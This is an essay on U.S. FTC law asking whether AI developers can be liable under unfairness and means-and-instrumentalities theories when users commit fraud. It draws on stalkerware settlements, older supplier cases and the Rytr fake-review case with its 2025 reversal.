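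In November 2008 a federal court halted all sales of CyberSpy's monitoring program, RemoteSpy, as the FTC announced at the time. Less than three weeks later, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Preliminary Injunctive Order* (2008) replaced the ban with a narrower one. The judge accepted that RemoteSpy might well have legitimate uses, such as letting a parent monitor a child. But CyberSpy's advertising and instructions were aimed at people who wanted to install it secretly on someone else's computer. "In light of these marketing efforts", the judge wrote, "the potential for devastating abuse far outweighs the possibility of benign use." The order therefore barred CyberSpy from promoting secret installation and from helping buyers disguise the program, but did not forbid all sales.

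The same order contains the clearest statement in these cases on whether strangers count as consumers. The judge held that "in limited circumstances" the word includes people whose privacy a product invades without their knowledge, and cited an earlier ruling against Accusearch, a website that sold people's phone records. The Ninth Circuit had treated the bank account owners in *Neovi* as consumers without discussing the point. The two decisions give the FTC a reasonable basis for protecting people who never used an AI service, though a higher court could read the statute more narrowly.

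Eleven years after the first CyberSpy order, the FTC brought a case against Retina-X Studios, which had sold more than 15,000 subscriptions to three apps for monitoring phones. In *Prepared Remarks for Retina-X Studios, LLC Press Call*, Smith (2019), then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, called it the agency's first case involving a stalking app. The company's legal policies stated that the apps were for watching children and employees, but the FTC alleged that it did nothing to check this and told buyers how to remove an app's icon so that the phone's user would not notice the app. Smith called the apps "uniquely suited to illegal and dangerous uses".

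The FTC's *Complaint* against a third company, SpyFone, defined the unfair practice more broadly, as selling secret monitoring products "without taking reasonable steps" to ensure that buyers used them only for lawful purposes. The alleged facts were narrower than that wording, which on its own could describe almost any seller of a product that criminals also use. The FTC called the stated purpose of monitoring children and employees a pretext, because parents and employers would not typically want an app that could send fake text messages from the phone or might void the phone's warranty. SpyFone also labeled its software "System Service" in the phone's settings to make it harder to recognize.

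The three cases ended in settlements with very different terms:

| Case | Could the company keep selling such software? | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| CyberSpy (2010) | Yes, on conditions | The program must announce itself and obtain consent on the monitored computer, unless the buyer enters that computer's administrator password. CyberSpy must limit each license to three installations in most cases and supervise its resellers. |
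| Retina-X (2019) | Yes, on conditions | The app may not require the buyer to bypass the phone's security. Buyers must state a lawful purpose in their own words and prove that they are authorized users on the phone's service account. The app must show an icon, except on a child's phone if a parent turns it off. |
| SpyFone (2021) | No | The company and its chief executive may not sell any surveillance product. They must delete the data they collected illegally and notify the owners of monitored phones. |

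The conditions come from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Stipulated Final Order for Permanent Injunction* (2010) and the FTC's *Decision and Order* against Retina-X, and the ban comes from the FTC's settlement with SpyFone. The first two orders rely mainly on proof that the buyer has some right to monitor the device. This safeguard resembles the small deposits at Qchex and lets lawful uses continue. It is imperfect, since an abusive husband may well know the password to his wife's computer.

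SpyFone's chief executive, Scott Zuckerman, asked the FTC in June 2025 to cancel or loosen the order. The agency refused on December 8, according to EPIC's *FTC Denies Stalkerware CEO's Attempt to Evade Consent Decree* (2025). It found that he had shown no change in law or facts that justified reopening the case, and much of its reasoning concerned the data security terms. Because of that, the refusal is not a new ruling that selling without reasonable checks is unfair, but it kept an order that rested partly on that theory in force after a change of administration.

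### The facts that recur

No court has derived a test from these cases, but some facts recur. Abuse was easy. A copied account number was enough at Qchex, and CyberSpy supplied instructions. The companies also had reason to expect abuse, given the complaints to Qchex, the earlier attacks on Wyndham, and the spyware sellers' own advertisements and manuals. In each case, the company had omitted or badly applied a fairly inexpensive precaution.

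The scale of the misuse mattered less consistently. Qchex and Wyndham involved hundreds of thousands of checks or card numbers. In its spyware complaints, the FTC gave no count of the stalkers among the buyers and relied instead on what the products were designed to do. Evidence of how a product was designed or marketed can apparently make up for missing numbers, at least in a settlement or at an early stage of a case.

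The companies also took part in the harm as it happened. Qchex produced each check and often mailed it. CyberSpy and SpyFone collected the victims' data and displayed it to the buyers on a website. A knife manufacturer, by contrast, has no role after the sale. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers is more like Qchex in this respect, because it processes each request itself and could refuse it.

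### A text model, a voice cloner and a programming interface

In the retired teacher's case, the email-writing service wrote thousands of fake bank messages, while Qchex only put the user's information into the form of a check. But the service did less than Qchex to complete the crime, because the user sent the messages and collected the money, and could have written any one of them by hand. The FTC would have a stronger argument about the thousands of messages than about a single one, because the service made it easy to produce that many. Its argument would be stronger still if the service also sent them.

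It is hard to identify a precaution that would impose little burden. Refusing to write messages in the name of a real bank would stop some fraud, but it would also block banks' own employees and companies that send fake phishing emails to train their staff. The service could instead limit the number of such messages from a new account, or suspend accounts after credible reports from banks. If it ignored those reports and kept filling the same customer's orders, its position would look much like Qchex's.

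A voice-cloning service fits the cases better. Few fraudsters could convincingly imitate a stranger's grandson without such a tool, and the imitation makes the lie believable. The court in *Neovi* stressed that Qchex's checks looked legitimate to the people who received them, and a familiar voice has much the same effect. The company also has one obvious fact to verify, which is whether the speaker consented. If it skipped this step after repeated reports of fraud, it would have trouble arguing that the injury was unpredictable. Advertising that users could fool anyone's family would further weaken its position under the *CyberSpy* order, even if most customers used the service for legitimate purposes such as narrating audiobooks.

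A developer that offers a model through a programming interface sells access to other businesses, called deployers, whose software sends requests to the model automatically. The developer may see only the text of those requests and know nothing about the people making them. *Windward* suggests that this distance is no defense when the warning signs are strong enough. If banks told a developer that 40% of the messages from one deployer's service were fraudulent, the developer would be in roughly the position of Wholesale Capital. The deployer could also be liable, since *Neovi* allows for more than one perpetrator.

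A developer in that position can take precautions without identifying every user. The CyberSpy order required the company to monitor its resellers periodically and promptly drop those that broke the rules, and a developer could do the same with deployers. It should also avoid Qchex's mistake with emailed checks by screening the same requests on its API as on its own chatbot. Otherwise, fraudsters will presumably switch to the API.

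### Whether *Neovi* extends to general-purpose models

If the teacher's case reached the Ninth Circuit, the developer could argue that Qchex made only checks, and that a check drawn on somebody else's account is harmful by its nature, while a paragraph of text is not. An email asking a customer to confirm a payment may be honest or fraudulent depending on who sends it and why, which the model usually can't determine. Qchex could have removed most of its problem by verifying that the user controlled the bank account, but the developer of a text model has no comparable fact to verify.

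The other facts also favor the developer. More than half of the money drawn through Qchex came from accounts later frozen for fraud, while fraud may be a tiny share of a chatbot's use. Qchex also offered the public very little benefit. An expert for the FTC testified that large banks provided the same service more cheaply and securely, and the company replied only with a short statement from one of its executives, which the trial court refused to rely on. The Ninth Circuit therefore did not have to decide how Section 5 applies to a product that helps some criminals but is also very useful to millions of other people. The court also said that it was not deciding whether Section 5 covers aiding and abetting, but Section 5 would cover it if a company "causes" every predictable crime in which its product played a part.

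Most of these points concern the balance of harm and benefit, not causation. A fraudulent email does the same damage to the teacher whether such emails make up half of the model's outputs or one in a million. The court in *Neovi* did not rely on checks being inherently harmful. Checks on the site were harmless when the account holder ordered them, and Qchex couldn't tell those from unauthorized ones because it hadn't built a way to do so. The court also rejected the idea that a user's input makes the output the user's work alone. That reasoning applies more strongly to a model that composes the whole message from a one-line request.

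The reply works for some practices but not for others. If the FTC accused a developer merely of releasing a capable text model, it would be asking a court to treat general usefulness as a cause of crime, and *Neovi* gives little support for that. The case is a much better precedent against a developer that keeps serving an account after credible reports of fraud, or that sells copies of private people's voices without asking for their consent. Like Qchex, that developer keeps producing the output despite having a specific fact it could check or act on.

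Even then, the FTC would have to connect the output to actual or likely victims. That was easy with Qchex, because the company's database contained the checks, the amounts and the frozen accounts. A scam email usually doesn't show which model wrote it, and the fraudster may have edited it or combined the work of several models. The developer's logs might link the email to its model, if it kept them. Otherwise, the FTC would probably have to build its case on suspended accounts, seized computers and the testimony of convicted fraudsters.

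## Supplying others with the means to deceive

The FTC can also accuse a supplier of deception even if the supplier never communicated with a consumer. Under the "means and instrumentalities" theory, a business violates Section 5 by supplying others with the means to deceive consumers. This definition could cover almost any tool a fraudster finds useful, so most of the argument is about the theory's limits.

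The theory goes back to *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery Co.* (1922), an unfair competition case decided before the ban on deceptive practices. Winsted sold underwear to shops in cartons labeled "Natural Wool" or "Australian Wool", although some of it was only a tenth wool. The company argued that it had deceived none of its customers because the trade understood these labels. An appeals court apparently agreed, but the Supreme Court did not. Justice Brandeis wrote that the labels still misled a substantial part of the public, and that someone who "furnishes another with the means of consummating a fraud" is a wrongdoer.

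Brandeis also found that the deception came mainly from the words on the labels, not from dishonest retailers. The false statement that reached consumers through the shops was Winsted's own. When a fraudster asks a chatbot for a fake bank message, it is less clear whose false statement reaches the victim.

In its December 2025 order on Rytr, the FTC listed "at least three situations" in which the theory may apply: when a supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, provides a product that is inherently deceptive, or knows or has reason to know that a customer will use its product to violate Section 5.

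### Deceptive marketing material

Regina made floor polishers and vacuum cleaners and gave retailers "suggested list prices" for them. Retailers printed these in newspaper advertisements next to a lower sale price, which made the sale price look like a bargain. Regina knew that shops seldom charged the list price. In *The Regina Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission* (1963), Judge Kalodner of the Third Circuit held that the company was as responsible as the retailers for advertisements it had helped to pay for. He held it liable for the other advertisements because it had given the retailers the means to deceive.

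The FTC did not have to prove that Regina meant to deceive anyone. The order was narrower, however, because it barred the company from supplying a list price only if it knew or had reason to know that the price was higher than local shops usually charged. A few months later, Regina asked the agency to cancel the order, arguing that its conduct was no longer a violation under new FTC guides on pricing. The FTC (1964) modified the order instead.

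The FTC settled a case against Shell Oil over Vektron, an ingredient for fuel additives. According to Swindle (2000), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle*, Shell's promotional materials described a test in which an engine ran on treated gasoline for 5,000 miles, after which the car gained 32 feet, about two car lengths, when accelerating from 15 to 70 miles per hour. Two customers, Castrol and Blue Coral/Slick 50, mixed Vektron into their own products and printed the 32-foot figure on the packaging. But many such products treat only one tank of gasoline, which lasts about 300 miles.

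The majority thought that Shell had supplied unsubstantiated claims and encouraged its customers to repeat them. Pitofsky, Anthony and Thompson (2000) wrote in *Public Statement of Chairman Pitofsky, Commissioner Anthony and Commissioner Thompson* that having a "sophisticated" company between the supplier and the consumer is not necessarily a defense. In their view, a supplier is liable if it passes on a misleading claim "with knowledge or reason to expect that consumers may possibly be deceived".

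Swindle agreed that sophistication is not always a defense but thought that Castrol had made its own claims. Shell had told customers to assess their own products, and both companies had paid Shell to test those products. None of the tests showed a significant gain. Nobody alleged that Shell had approved or paid for the advertising. Swindle still found the packaging "a much closer question", because the figure on it exactly matched the result of Shell's test.

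Suppose a company sells an AI marketing tool with a library of ready-made testimonials from customers who do not exist. A shop subscribes and posts twenty of them on its website. The company is in much the same position as Regina, as it would be if it had sold the testimonials in a printed booklet. The shop's knowledge that they were false would not help the company, because the retailers' knowledge did not help Winsted. Terms of service that told shops to post only genuine reviews would probably not help much either.

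The developer of the model behind the tool did not write the library, so it is not liable under *Regina*. The case is also a poor fit if the model writes each testimonial on request, because the company has not chosen the false statement in advance. The FTC faced that problem in the Rytr case.

### Products that are inherently deceptive

The FTC's example of an inherently deceptive product is the punchboard, a board containing hidden numbers. A shopper paid to punch one out and won merchandise if the number was lucky. Gellman Brothers of Minneapolis advertised punchboards in a catalog and sent most of its 40,000 copies to other states. The company challenged an FTC order against this business in *Gellman v. FTC* (1961). The Eighth Circuit regarded it as well established that selling such boards violated Section 5.

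*Gellman* is an odd precedent for deception because the finding against the company was that selling goods by lottery is contrary to public policy and therefore unfair. Four customers would have testified that winners received the prizes they had been promised, which were worth more than the price of a punch. Since Congress changed the unfairness test in 1994, being contrary to public policy would not be enough to make a practice unfair either.

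The case may still help the FTC because those four customers added the prize notice themselves after they received the boards. The seller of an unfinished tool can therefore be liable even though the customer completes it, as a user does by typing a prompt. But unlike a general-purpose AI model, a punchboard had one obvious use, whatever the customer wrote on it.

Winsted's labels are a better example of inherent deception, and a more recent example involves software. Kelley Drye's *The FTC's Proposed Impersonation Scam Rule* (2022) recounts that the FTC alleged Support.com had deliberately given the retailer Office Depot a deceptive program, designed to make customers think they needed to buy computer repairs.

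An AI equivalent might be a model that a developer tunes only to pose as an employee of a particular bank's fraud department and request passcodes, then sells to anyone who pays. Unless the buyer is the bank, any use of the model on the bank's customers will mislead them. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, gave the similar example of a tool designed to make deepfakes of officials from the IRS, the federal tax agency. Lekas, a critic of the FTC's case against Rytr, considers Khan's example consistent with the traditional theory because the tool's design enables deception.

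The developer might reply that banks could use the model to train employees to recognize scams. The December 2025 order gives this reply some support, since it says it is "plainly wrong" to call a product inherently deceptive if it has a legitimate use that benefits consumers. Read literally, this would protect any seller who could name one such use.

*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) takes a more workable position. Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman the next year, opposed the original case against Rytr but might have supported it if the tool really had "no or de minimis legitimate use". Under that approach, the FTC could ask whether any bank had bought the model or whether the seller had even offered it to one. If not, the training purpose would look like a pretext, as the FTC said of SpyFone's claim that its app was for parents and employers. The developer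 of the general-purpose model that the seller built on would not be liable on this ground, because that model has many other uses.

### Customers the supplier knows are deceiving people

*Waltham Watch Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1963) concerned the licensing of a famous name for use on imported clocks. The original Waltham Watch Company, founded in Massachusetts in 1849, had stopped making clocks. A new company in Chicago acquired the name and licensed it to David Singer for fifty cents per clock, with a minimum of $50,000 a year. Singer imported clocks from West Germany and charged members of the public for the right to distribute them. The advertisements called the clocks a "Product of WALTHAM WATCH COMPANY since 1850".

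The license required Singer to get written approval for all advertising. Muriel Singer, David's wife, testified that they mailed proposed advertisements to Waltham and went ahead if they heard nothing back. Waltham's officers knew of many complaints but did not cancel the license until more than two months after the FTC filed its case. By then, Singer was also behind on royalties. Duffy (1963), in *Waltham Watch Company v. Federal Trade Commission*, held that the company "could not sit back and ignore the complaints".

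Ferguson reads the case as a rule about products with both lawful and unlawful uses. On this reading, a trademark license is normally harmless, but Waltham's knowledge of the fraud made this one a means of deception. The reading is fair, although the Waltham name itself misled people, so it was not quite a neutral tool. Duffy also relied on the principle that a trademark's owner may not let others use it to deceive the public.

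Suppose a bank sends the developer of a general chatbot 300 fraudulent messages and evidence that they came from one business account. The developer finds the messages in its logs, does nothing and keeps charging the account $2,000 a month. Like Waltham, it has received specific complaints about a paying customer and can stop supplying that customer. It can also act much faster than Waltham could, since closing an account takes minutes. A ban on fraud in its terms of service would be no better a defense than Waltham's unenforced right to approve advertisements.

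The developer's violation in this example would be that it kept serving the fraud ring, not that it offered the chatbot to the public. If the developer closed the account promptly, the FTC would have little basis for a complaint under this theory, though it might still argue that weak safeguards were unfair. The case would be harder if the bank had reported only that some unidentified users were committing fraud.

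### Unfairness, and helping someone else's fraud

The FTC can often describe the same conduct in more than one way, but it has to prove different things:

| | Unfair practice | Means and instrumentalities | Aiding and abetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must anyone deceive consumers? | No | Generally yes | Only if deception is the wrong that the supplier assisted |
| What must the supplier know? | No separate knowledge requirement, but predictable harm makes causation easier to prove | Depends on the situation; knowledge or reason to know for a product with lawful uses | That the other person is committing the wrong, and its own role in it |
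| Does the FTC have to weigh benefits? | Yes | No, though a legitimate use can show that a product is not inherently deceptive | No |
| Does Section 5 cover it? | Yes | Yes, within disputed limits | Doubtful |

The Qchex case was about unfairness, so the FTC had to weigh harm against benefits but did not need to show that the company had made or passed on a false statement. *Waltham* was about deception, and no one weighed the benefit to people who liked their clocks against the distributors' losses. A developer with a very useful product therefore can't rely on its best argument, that the benefits outweigh the harm, when the FTC uses the deception theory, so the limits on that theory matter more to it.

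Those limits are not settled. Kelley Drye points out that several FTC complaints using the theory did not list knowledge as something the agency had to prove, although the facts in those cases often included evidence of it. For a supplier to be liable, the statement its customer repeats must also be deceptive under Section 5, as Ferguson notes.

The third column, aiding and abetting, causes the most legal trouble. It means knowingly giving substantial help to someone else who commits a fraud. Critics say that Section 5 does not prohibit aiding and abetting, and that the FTC has been using "means and instrumentalities" to pursue it anyway. They rely on *Central Bank of Denver* (1994), a Supreme Court decision about securities fraud.

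In *Central Bank v. First Interstate Bank*, Kennedy (1994) wrote for a 5–4 majority that investors could not sue a bank for aiding an alleged securities fraud. Central Bank was the trustee for $26 million in bonds. Its own appraiser thought an appraisal connected with the 1988 bonds looked optimistic and suggested an outside review, but the bank agreed to delay the review until six months after those bonds went on sale. The issuer defaulted before the review was complete, and the investors sued. Kennedy reasoned that the securities statute prohibits making a misleading statement or committing a manipulative act but does not mention aiding, and that Congress "knew how" to impose liability for aiding because it had done so in other statutes.

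Section 5 does not mention aiding and abetting either. The decision concerned a different statute and a suit by private investors, whereas Congress expressly gave the FTC power to enforce Section 5. But this distinction gives the FTC only limited help, because Kennedy's argument starts from the wording of the statute, regardless of who is suing. Kennedy also noted that Congress has passed no general law on civil aiding and abetting, even for suits by the government. Swindle concluded that the FTC "may well be precluded" from bringing such cases under Section 5.

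The FTC treats supplying the means of deception as a violation in itself, not as assistance with someone else's violation. In a March 2024 notice about a proposed rule on impersonation, the agency acknowledged that the FTC Act, unlike the statute behind its telemarketing rule, has no language authorizing liability for those who assist and facilitate. It relied instead on a "long line of case law" that treats the supplier as directly liable.

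That answer is convincing for *Winsted* and *Regina*, where the supplier's own false label or price reached the public. It is less convincing for some other cases. Ferguson cites several decisions from the 1940s and 1950s in which courts described supplying gambling devices as aiding and abetting. In 2008, the FTC told Congress that the theory was an alternative way to "reach secondary actors". A court that took *Central Bank* seriously could keep the cases about labels and price lists and reject the rest.

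The fraud ring's chatbot falls between these groups. Swindle would hold a supplier liable only if it used someone else as a conduit for its own misrepresentations, but accepted that this includes someone who writes a deceptive telemarketing script. A developer whose chatbot writes a complete message for the fraudster to send unchanged is closer to that scriptwriter than to Shell, whose customers wrote their own advertisements. But the fraudster chose the lie. The FTC's argument is strongest after the bank's warning, when the developer knows what the messages are for and its servers still generate them. It is weak if the developer has only sold access to a capable model.

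In its December 2025 order, issued under Ferguson, the FTC still accepted that a supplier that knows or has reason to know of a customer's violation can be liable even if its product has lawful uses. Anyone who wants to narrow the theory further will therefore probably have to persuade a court rather than the present FTC.

### Misuse that deceives no consumer

Suppose a user has a coding model find a flaw in a water utility's control software, then exploits the flaw to shut down the pumps. Thousands of homes lose water, but nobody has told a consumer anything false, so the developer did not supply the means to deceive consumers, even if it knew what the user was planning.

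The attack might instead begin with a fake email to one of the utility's engineers. That is deception, but the victim is an employee at work rather than a buyer. The FTC could point out that the people misled in *Waltham* included would-be distributors as well as shoppers. But those distributors were paying for a business opportunity, and treating the engineer the same way would be a considerable stretch.

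The FTC might also argue that the attacker committed an unfair practice and that the developer supplied the means for it. The punchboard cases offer some support. *Wren Sales Company v. Federal Trade Commission* concerned a company that supplied the means of running lotteries, and the Seventh Circuit had earlier held such lotteries to be unfair. The 2025 order likewise refers to customers who will "violate Section 5", not only to those who will deceive. But the lottery operators were selling merchandise, and it is much harder to describe a saboteur or a foreign military unit as engaging in an unfair trade practice.

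The same problem arises if a user gets help making a pathogen, or publishes a fake sexual image of a classmate and labels it as fake. The FTC would then normally have to show that the developer's own practice was unfair or that the developer had made misleading claims about the model's safety.

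## The Rytr case, from complaint to reversal

In September 2024 the FTC used both the unfairness theory and the means-and-instrumentalities theory against Rytr, an AI writing service. Fifteen months later the Commission, with different members but the same alleged facts before it, abandoned both theories.

### The product and its review feature

According to the FTC's complaint, Rytr's website generated text for 43 purposes, which the company called "use cases", including emails, blog posts, story plots and search ads. A free plan limited how much text a user could generate each month. A $9 monthly plan allowed 100,000 characters, and a $29 monthly plan had no limit. Every plan covered all 43 use cases. Rytr earned $3.8 million between June 2022 and May 2023.

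In April 2021, Rytr added a use case called "Testimonial & Review". The user filled in a name and a title for the review, then chose a language, a tone such as "convincing" or "worried", a level of creativity, and a number of versions from one to three. The user could copy the result and post it anywhere.

Rytr could generate a detailed review from very little input. When one user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", it wrote in the voice of a delighted owner whose dog smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. Another user entered "this roofing contractor" and "roof damage repair", and the resulting review praised the contractor's fair price, punctual work and handling of the insurance paperwork. In a third review, the supposed author was a roofer who had used the company for over two years, which the user hadn't mentioned either.

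Rytr's records showed that 630 subscribers had generated more than 100 reviews each, 114 had generated more than 1,000, and 24 had generated more than 10,000. One subscriber generated over 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services. Another generated more than 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, an average of nearly one a minute. If Rytr counted every version separately, that subscriber may have made only a third as many requests, or about 420 a day. A third, who had signed up with a business email address, generated thousands of reviews of a business with the same name.

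### The complaint and the ban

The FTC published its complaint and a proposed settlement on September 25, 2024, as part of a group of AI cases it called Operation AI Comply. Lina Khan, then the chair, and two other commissioners supported the case. Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented.

The first count alleged that Rytr had supplied subscribers with the means to deceive consumers. The second alleged that it was unfair to offer a service that could quickly generate unlimited reviews and that created false ones. The majority expected a "glut of fake reviews" to take sales from honest businesses and lead shoppers to waste money on bad products.

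Rytr settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the Commission made the order final on December 16 by a vote of 3–2. The twenty-year order barred the company from selling any service dedicated to generating customer reviews or testimonials, or advertised or offered for that purpose. Rytr paid nothing and had dropped the feature before the FTC announced the case.

The order removed only a product designed for writing reviews. Truth in Advertising (2024), an advocacy group that supported the settlement, pointed out that it left more than forty other tools alone. A subscriber could presumably still have asked one of those tools for a review of dog shampoo, since the underlying model could still write one.

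### The majority's argument and the dissents

The majority's case for both counts rested on four claims:

1. Rytr's tool added specific, often important details that the user had not supplied.
2. A review with those details would almost certainly be false for a user who posted it.
3. The tool therefore had little or no legitimate use, and its likely only use was to help subscribers post fake reviews.
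4. Shoppers could not tell those reviews from real ones and would lose money by relying on them.

The samples are good evidence that the tool invented details, since the words "dog shampoo" contain no information about how much a particular dog sheds. Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, argued that this could be useful. A dog owner might not think to mention shedding until reading the draft, might then remember that the dog had been shedding more, and would correct the review. That is a sensible account of how an honest person might write one review, but it does not explain 83,000 reviews of moving companies. Holyoak conceded in a footnote that some of the high-volume drafts seemed likely to have been fake if anyone had used them.

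Both dissenters stressed that the FTC had not identified a single Rytr review that anyone had posted. The majority assumed that subscribers would post the drafts unchanged, but Ferguson pointed out that a person who removes the errors from a first draft has deceived nobody. Holyoak also asked why Rytr would offer three versions to compare if it expected users to post them blindly. This point is weak, because someone posting fake reviews in bulk also needs them to differ.

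The lack of evidence that any fake review had been published was a serious gap, and the FTC might have been able to fill it. It knew which garage door companies one subscriber had generated reviews for, and could have searched review sites for the same sentences. Still, the statute covers practices that are *likely* to cause injury, so the FTC did not strictly need a published fake. It is hard to think of an honest reason to generate 39,200 reviews of replica goods in a month, and the majority could reasonably infer that the heaviest users were posting fakes or selling them to someone who would.

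The claim that the tool had almost no legitimate use was much broader, because it covered every subscriber. Ferguson called it unsupported and thought the lawful use was obvious, since many people find it hard to write a short, thoughtful review. Truth in Advertising replied that honest consumers have no financial reason to buy a tool for writing reviews. But a subscriber who paid for help with emails also got the review feature, and the free plan included it too. An honest business might also use the tool to draft a testimonial for a real customer to correct and approve.

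The majority had no good basis for saying that almost none of the review feature's ordinary users were honest, because the FTC offered no evidence about how those users behaved. The groups of heavy users total at most 768 accounts, while Rytr's website claimed more than eight million writers. That figure may be inflated, and most of those writers may never have opened the review feature.

Holyoak objected separately to the deception count, arguing that a supplier is directly liable only for its own misrepresentations and that Rytr had made none. Users chose the tone and decided whether the review would be favorable and whether to post it. Her argument is only partly convincing, because Rytr's software wrote the sentence about the shinier coat. But that sentence was part of a private draft that might never reach anyone, unlike Winsted's labels, which went onto goods meant for shoppers.

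In its comment on the settlement, Consumer Reports (2024), a nonprofit that tests products, criticized both dissents for not discussing the damage that fake reviews do. It noted that Amazon claimed to have detected more than 250 million fake reviews in 2023. It also proposed a more careful theory than the majority's. Under this theory, Rytr had to take cost-effective precautions against likely abuse, as Qchex should have done with its checks, but was not strictly liable for whatever its users did.

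The FTC could have based the unfairness count on Rytr's failure to take such a precaution. A limit of 100 reviews per account would have affected at most 768 accounts since the feature began, and no occasional reviewers. Fraudsters could have opened more accounts, but that would have been slower and easier to notice. The majority mentioned the lack of a limit, but it charged Rytr with offering the service at all, and the order banned the service instead of requiring a limit. Holyoak was therefore right that the remedy was too broad, even though some of Rytr's subscribers were almost certainly misusing the service.

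### Pencils and word processors

In his best-known argument, Ferguson pointed out that pencils, paper, printers, smartphones, word processors and billboards can all help someone write or spread a false review. If a company violates Section 5 merely because someone could use its product to deceive, he argued, the makers of all these things are violating it too.

He supported this with two Supreme Court decisions about copyright. In *Sony* (1984), the Court held that selling video recorders did not violate copyright law because the machines were capable of substantial lawful uses, even though buyers could also use them to copy television programs illegally. In *Grokster* (2005), it held that companies distributing file-sharing software could be liable despite the software's lawful uses because they had intended to promote illegal copying. Neither decision interprets the FTC Act, but they show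 roughly where Ferguson would draw the line. He would hold a supplier liable only if it knew about the wrongdoing or meant to encourage it.

The comparison with pencils fully refutes the claim that possible misuse is enough for liability. It doesn't refute the majority's allegation that misuse was the tool's *likely only* use, because no one would say that of a pencil. The majority failed to prove that allegation, but this is a problem with its evidence.

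Rytr also differs from a pencil maker in ways that matter to liability. Its software composed the reviews on request, which a pencil cannot do. Unlike a pencil maker, the company had records of how many reviews each subscriber had generated, and it could have limited or closed an account at any time. A freelance writer is a closer comparison. But a freelancer who wrote thousands of glowing reviews for one seller of replica handbags could hardly claim not to have noticed, whereas Rytr's employees may never have looked.

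The argument works better for a general chatbot, which can write reviews but has no feature dedicated to them. The same is largely true of a word processor with a built-in AI assistant. If the majority's theory had covered products like these, Ferguson's warning about "honest innovators" would have been hard to answer.

### How the FTC set the order aside

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which followed from an executive order President Trump signed in January. The plan instructed the FTC to make sure that investigations begun under the previous administration did not advance theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". It also told the agency to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, and to seek to change or cancel those that imposed such a burden. Bloomberg Law's *FTC's AI Enforcement Review Gives Companies Chance at Reprieve*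 (2025) reported that more than a dozen orders, decrees and injunctions were under review.

The Rytr reversal of December 22, 2025 was the first action the FTC took to carry out the plan, according to Inside Privacy. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* notes that in 25 years the agency had reopened only a handful of decisions on its own initiative and had nearly always modified the order rather than canceling it.

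Ferguson, by then the chairman, and Mark Meador made the decision. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) reported that they were the only members of the five-seat commission. None of the three commissioners who had approved the settlement took part. The FTC may reopen an order if the facts or the law have changed, or if the public interest requires it, and the two commissioners relied on the public interest. Normally the agency must first give the company notice and thirty days to respond, but Rytr agreed to the cancellation and waived that right. As a result, nobody involved in the proceeding had any reason to defend the 2024 order.

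The FTC compared the deception count with the three situations in which it accepts means and instrumentalities liability, and found that none applied. Rytr had not itself created deceptive marketing material. Its service was not inherently deceptive, because a user could treat a generated review as a first draft. Although some subscribers had generated large numbers of reviews, the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew or had reason to know that those subscribers were using the reviews illegally.

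This reasoning is mostly sound, but it is unfair to the complaint in two places. The commissioners wrote that the complaint "acknowledges" honest uses such as creating an editable first draft. The paragraph they cited mentions only that the service generates "genuine-sounding, detailed reviews quickly and with little user effort", which the majority had meant as an accusation. The commissioners also described the heaviest users as having generated "hundreds or even thousands" of reviews, when the largest figure was over 83,000. That difference is important in judging what Rytr had reason to know.

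On the unfairness count, the commissioners found no facts showing that substantial injury was likely and no real comparison of harms and benefits. That was enough to reject the claim, so they did not discuss whether shoppers could have avoided the harm.

The finding of an undue burden on innovation depended entirely on these legal conclusions. The commissioners reasoned that Rytr had broken no law, so the order protected no one and any burden it imposed was undue. They did not estimate the burden, which may have been small, at least for Rytr, because it had given up the feature before the order existed. Holyoak was concerned that other developers follow such settlements and become more cautious. This is plausible, but the commissioners cited no company that had done so. The finding therefore offers little guidance for a case in which a developer has violated Section 5 and the remedy would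 be expensive. The Action Plan cannot settle such a case either, because it instructs the agency but does not amend the statute.

### What the reversal settles

The decision ended Rytr's obligations, but it settles only that these two commissioners found this complaint insufficient on its facts. Other companies can infer from it that the present FTC will not sue over a generative tool merely because customers might misuse it. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, concludes that the agency now wants a concrete connection between a company's conduct and a recognized violation before it restricts an AI product.

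Under Ferguson's chairmanship, the FTC's AI cases have mostly concerned what companies say about their own products. Workado, one of DiResta's examples, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and claimed that training on blog posts and Wikipedia entries made it more accurate for average users. The FTC alleged that the tool's model was built mainly for academic writing. Ferguson had supported a similar case, against the AI legal service DoNotPay, on the same day he dissented in Rytr.

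The FTC still pursues fake reviews, but it now concentrates on the businesses that publish them. In December 2025 it sent companies warning letters about its 2024 rule on reviews. DLA Piper (2025) reads the letters as a sign that the agency will enforce the rule deliberately, not only when it finds a violation during another investigation. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) describes the FTC's change in focus as a move from the technology to the conduct. Pursuing publishers makes sense if they are easy to find, as a garage door company with a website and a phone number usually is, but someone who sells reviews through temporary accounts may not be.

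The reversal does not give developers immunity. No court reviewed the 2024 order or its cancellation, and neither binds state attorneys general. A future Commission could return to the majority's theory, though it should bring better evidence if it does. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* reports that the current Commission, under the same chairman, has since opened an investigation of leading AI developers. The FTC accused only Rytr, so neither decision addressed whether a model's developer could be liable for a review feature that a separate deployer had built on the model.

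The reversal also left more room for liability than Ferguson's dissent might have suggested. There he mentioned suppliers with "reason to know", but concluded that the government must show at least that a defendant *knew* it was participating in someone else's violation. The 2025 order accepts either knowledge or reason to know. A supplier that had obvious evidence of fraud could therefore be liable even if the FTC could not prove that anyone there knew about the fraud.

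### The same case with different facts

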